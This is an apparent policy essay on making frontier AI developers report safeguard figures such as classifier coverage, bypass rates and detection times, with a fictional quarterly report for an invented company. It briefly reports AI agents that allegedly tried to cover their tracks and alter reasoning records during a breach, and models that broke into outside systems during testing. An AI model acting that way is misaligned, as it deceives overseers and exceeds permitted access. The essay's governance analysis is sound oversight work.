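Researchers, companies and officials have proposed something like each of these, but none of the proposals would make developers report availability, coverage or a bypass rate. The closest is a plan to publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, which would count successful attempts but not failed ones.

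### Leaving the law as it is

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, thinks developers should be responsible for making their technology safe. He said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and a slower pace for the whole industry. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) similarly suggested that the biggest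 companies may want rules that block new competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Regulatory capture is most worrying for rules that let the government block a release, because a newcomer may not survive a long delay. Reporting coverage is far less of a burden, and a revenue threshold would exempt most newcomers. Large companies could still gain an advantage by persuading regulators to base the definitions on records those companies already keep.

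A better argument for waiting is that early rules may lock in the wrong measures. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, recognizes this risk and presents California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. But SB 53 doesn't collect safeguard figures, so waiting won't produce that evidence for safeguards. The report also concludes that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

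Without a new requirement, outsiders would still depend on companies to look for gaps in their safeguards and choose to publish them. If a company reported no gaps, outsiders would have no way to check whether it had looked.

There may be no federal requirement, regardless of the merits. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

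### A wider duty to report incidents

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events that are likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of AI risks, even if nobody was hurt. These could include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and events that reveal "safety and security failures". Anthropic's feedback-platform gap would fit the last category. Arnold and Llerena would require only short reports for this wide range of events and detailed reports for a narrower group. If reporting would interfere with an emergency response, a company could send a simple notice and explain later.

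They would also give agencies the power to investigate and to revise the definition of an incident as some kinds of events become familiar. After any safeguard failure, an agency could then ask for the kind of details missing from OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach, such as how long the company took to detect and contain the problem.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposed a smaller change. Companies would have to report stolen model weights even if the theft injured nobody, but a loss of control only if it caused death or injury. Anthropic's own gap would still not qualify. According to Stanton, Amodei's November outline would require disclosure of "serious incidents" attributed to a model, with sensitive details going to evaluators or regulators. A harmless gap would count only if the law defined "serious" broadly.

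*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it after reviewing the reports received, because overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes buried useful reports among irrelevant ones. California has since taken this narrow approach in SB 53.

A law could use a numerical threshold to limit which failures companies must report, without requiring that the failure caused harm. For example, it could require a report whenever a safeguard that a company uses to justify a release misses more than 10,000 requests. Anthropic's feedback platforms generated about 400,000 exchanges a day, so that gap would have passed the threshold in under an hour. However, the reporting deadline would start only when the company discovered the gap. If Anthropic understood the problem when it closed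 the gap in April 2026, a regulator with a 15-day deadline would have learned of it three or four months before the public disclosure in August, but not during the eleven months that the gap was open.

Late discovery is the main weakness of any duty to report incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 publicly known AI incidents from 2020 to 2026 and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24, or 5%. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases. The true share detected internally is probably higher, because when companies find problems themselves, they can fix them before the public hears of them. The study also excluded malicious misuse, so the figure is weak evidence about jailbreaks.

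A definition that depends on a model's behavior adds another delay, because a company may not know within 15 days how the model behaved. In late September, more than two months after the Hugging Face breach, Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI said that OpenAI's agents had tried to "cover their tracks" and alter the records of their reasoning (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). That behavior would help meet the deception condition in the state laws. Europe's definition doesn't depend on deception, and OpenAI did report the breach to the European AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

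A regulator could check incident reports against the company's internal fault records and complaints from outsiders. Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. Ordinary users would rarely notice a missing classifier, but contractors hired to test AI systems with dangerous questions might.

### Confidential figures at fixed intervals

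A company required to report figures regularly must do so whether or not it recognizes that it has had an incident. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reports, particularly on models that companies use internally, and cite METR's argument that companies otherwise have a reason to rush assessments before a release. They also want minimum requirements for the assessments. If a company must report only when it assesses a risk, it can avoid reporting by not assessing the risk. Requiring a fixed list of safeguard figures would remove that option.

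*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also calls for companies to track continuously whether their safeguards work. It criticizes one framework that used a monitor to look for harmful actions by agents but didn't measure whether the monitor was effective. But its recommendation is about what companies should write in their own frameworks and doesn't include sending the results to a regulator.

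Companies could give the regulator confidential figures that cover gaps still open and dangerous to publish. The figures would reveal a wrong setting that lasted for months, provided the company included the affected route in its count. They would omit undetected bypasses and could arrive too late for a fault that lasted a few days. The regulator could check them by sampling requests from the model's servers and looking for the matching classifier records.

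Arnold and Llerena suggest laws could let companies anonymize and aggregate their reports, so that nobody punishes a company for finding its own problems. This would work poorly for coverage because there are few leading developers. If four companies had 100% coverage and a fifth had 90%, the average would be 98%, and the regulator wouldn't know which company to inspect. It would be better for the regulator to see each company's figure but publish only the combined one.

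The law must also say who else can see the reports. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that restrict sharing of companies' internal-use assessments, because a state agency with limited authority may be unable to act on what it learns. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending commercially sensitive details only to governments, while independent experts and other developers also receive information about risks and safeguards. Only developers that contribute information would receive any. The plan covers near misses and cases where internal procedures such as customer screening "were not effective or were not adopted". This comes close to asking about gaps in safeguards, but developers would describe the gaps without having to report how often they occurred.

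### Figures the public can see

The clearinghouse proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave is the most developed plan for publishing data on safeguard failures. It would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them on a common scale, and alert affected developers and government bodies at the same time. Researchers could describe their work publicly after developers had a limited time to fix the problems. The clearinghouse would pay researchers from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish the frequency and severity of jailbreaks in each model and the time taken to fix them.

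Because outsiders would supply the reports, a developer couldn't lower its count by cutting its own search team. But the count would depend on how many researchers attacked each model. If 500 people tested one model and 20 tested another, the first could easily have more reported jailbreaks even if it was safer. The clearinghouse would also miss most gaps on platforms that researchers couldn't use, as well as jailbreaks that criminals kept to themselves.

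A requirement to report the average time to fix jailbreaks would need careful wording. If a company fixed two jailbreaks in three days each and left another open for 200 days, its average would be three days, because the open one has no repair time yet. Publishing the age of every unfixed jailbreak would solve this. Researchers could check the published figures against their own submissions if their agreements with developers allowed it.

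A requirement could build on FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, the software-flaw coordination center. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released it in July 2026. Developers' participation is voluntary, but a law could require them to respond to the reports.

Anthropic proposes a different kind of public report, in which developers would publish a risk assessment at least every six months, with enough of their reasoning for outsiders to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. A company whose reasoning relied on a classifier would find it hard to meet that standard without saying how much traffic the classifier covered. But Anthropic's list of required contents includes descriptions of safeguards and no operating figures. A rule could fairly easily require these reports to include coverage figures, with the time limits and delayed publication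 needed for gaps that are still open.

### Tests run by someone else

Amodei's outline would require "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organizations they license, according to Stanton. The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei would also require every frontier company to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as its employees.

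Anthropic's June framework goes into more detail on evaluators' independence. Evaluators would gather information about safeguards, read the unredacted risk report and publish a review, including their view of the redactions. They would not be allowed to have a financial interest in the developer. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones.

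The value of testing depends on the tester's resources and authority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a framework of mandatory pre-release evaluations by CAISI, the US government's center for AI testing. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline, so an understaffed agency would have little influence. The institute adds that with only about five frontier developers, a government testing team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

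Testing the live product would reveal bypasses that developers cannot identify from their logs, as well as gaps in safeguards on any access route where the testers had an account. It would miss gaps on other routes and faults that began and ended between rounds of testing. A second team could check the results by repeating a sample of the attacks.

Pre-release testing can't replace disclosure for safeguards that run on servers, because somebody can disconnect a well-tested classifier after release. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory incident reporting by testing sufficiently before release and publishing a summary. That may be reasonable for some products, but it would be a mistake for these safeguards.

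### A quarterly report from an invented developer

The following example report uses a fictional company, Larkspur AI, and invented figures. It covers one safeguard, a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons, from January 1 to March 31, 2027.

| Access route | Answered requests that needed a check | Checked | Coverage | If the classifier breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur's own app | 1,200 million | 1,200 million | 100% | Stops answering |
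| API | 800 million | 798.4 million | 99.8% | Keeps answering |
| Contractor platforms | 10 million | 6 million | 60% | Stops answering |
| Staff, including use of unreleased models | 40 million | 40 million | 100% | Stops answering |
| Cloud partner | Not supplied | Not supplied | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total without cloud partner | 2,050 million | 2,044.4 million | 99.73% | |

| Other items | Result |
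|---|---|
| Availability | 99.8%; one outage of 4 hours 19 minutes |
| Longest undetected gap | 35 days 19 hours, on contractor platforms |
| Time to detect, then fix | Outage: 6 minutes, then 4 hours 13 minutes. Contractor gap: 35 days 19 hours, then 5 hours |
| Exemptions | 40 biology customers, 6 million requests; 3 internal tests, 2 million requests. Managers approved all of them in advance |
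| Known bypasses | 420 suspected, 31 confirmed, 2 serious; staff read 3,000 conversations |
| Independent tests | 18 of 200 attacks succeeded, and staff noticed 5 of the 18 within two weeks. Three expert teams had 40 hours each; one found a universal jailbreak, after 26 hours |
| Changes in method | Since February 5, Larkspur has counted requests at the model's servers, not product by product. It recounted January from stored logs. Without the newly added contractor platforms, total coverage would be 99.92% |

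*Coverage by access route* shows where requests went unchecked. During the outage, the app stopped answering, but the API let 1.6 million requests through unchecked. The contractor platforms handled 0.5% of the counted traffic but accounted for 71% of the unchecked requests. The total of 99.73% would hide this. The cloud partner's row is marked "unknown" so that nobody mistakes missing data for full coverage.

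*Availability* reflects only the outage, because the contractor gap didn't stop the classifier from running.

*The longest undetected gap* runs from the first traffic on the contractor platforms, which opened on January 1, until Larkspur found the problem on February 5.

*Time to detect and fix* distinguishes poor monitoring from slow repairs. Larkspur noticed the outage quickly but took hours to repair it. It overlooked the contractor gap for five weeks, then fixed it quickly. The average detection time would be about 18 days, which is far from the actual time in either case.

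*Exemptions* cover another 8 million requests that the coverage figures leave out. The regulator should also receive the reason for each exemption and a description of the protection that replaced the classifier, such as the sandbox for an internal test.

Companies report *known bypasses* alongside the number of conversations their staff read, so that a regulator can tell whether a later drop came from staff reading fewer conversations.

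*Independent tests* give a success rate of 9%, but with only 200 attacks, the margin of error runs from about 6% to 14%, so a result of 7% next quarter wouldn't show that the classifier had improved. The share that staff noticed is even less certain and could be anywhere from 13% to 51%. The expert teams' result shows how much skilled work an attack took, and the regulator could repeat the test with the same time limit.

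The *Changes in method* line explains why coverage looks worse than before. Larkspur found the contractor gap because it improved its count, and without this line the improvement would appear only as an unexplained drop in the headline figure. An inspector could start by asking to see the server records for the 4 million unchecked contractor requests.

### Which companies would have to report

Anthropic would apply its proposed duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its proposal would therefore cover a laboratory that spent $2 billion on research but earned only $50 million. California's stricter duties would not, because they have no spending test.

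Bommasani and colleagues advise matching a threshold to the purpose of the rule. Revenue helps show whether a company can afford engineers to prepare reports, but it is a poor guide to whether the company's model could help someone make a weapon. The computing power needed for training is easy to estimate before training begins. Test results come later but are a better measure of the danger. Anthropic expects that developers may eventually need less computing power to train a dangerous model, and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities.

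A reporting requirement could sensibly apply when a developer relies on a safeguard to make a dangerous model acceptable. This could include small companies, which might report only the safeguard's coverage and the longest gap in it. A company could avoid the requirement by no longer saying that it relies on the safeguard, so the requirement would also have to apply when an outside test finds that the model has dangerous abilities.

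### Unreleased models inside the company

A rule limited to public products would miss some of the most serious failures. According to Gioino, Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that companies have used models internally before much safety testing and without safeguards. Anthropic's models broke into outside companies' systems during tests while running without the monitoring and classifiers used on public versions. OpenAI's models were running in much the same way before the Hugging Face breach.

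Several proposals would cover internal use in some form. Anthropic's framework would include internal models in risk reports if they are substantially riskier than the public ones. Amodei's later outline would go further by requiring a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or starts using one internally, according to Stanton.

Internal reports would need some different figures. One agent can make thousands of requests during a single task, so the number of unmonitored agent runs may be more useful than the percentage of requests that were unmonitored. A company should also report how many staff with access to sensitive systems can run unmonitored agents. These figures could reveal how much research a company is doing, which is a good reason to keep them confidential.

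### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for others to download. Users can then run the model on their own computer without a classifier, or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer never sees those requests, so it can't calculate coverage for them, even under threat of a large fine.

To track how people use AI, Bommasani and colleagues suggest collecting information from the companies that distribute or run open models. Download sites could report the number of downloads, and cloud companies could report how many users or queries they serve. A regulator could extend this by also asking the cloud companies to report the coverage of any safeguards they operate.

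Suppose three cloud companies answer 500 million requests with an open-weight model in one quarter, and a classifier checks 99% of them. If people have also downloaded two million copies of the model, the 99% figure doesn't cover requests run on those copies. The report should list coverage for the downloaded copies as unknown rather than as 100%, which would be false, or 0%, which would be a guess.

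Outside testers could still measure how much time and money it takes to remove an open-weight model's refusals. They would have to do this before release to influence the release decision, since a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Developers of closed models could fairly complain that they would have to publish their gaps while an open-weight competitor had none to report. A regulator could partly answer this by showing unmeasured traffic next to measured traffic, so that a developer with no data didn't appear to have a perfect record.
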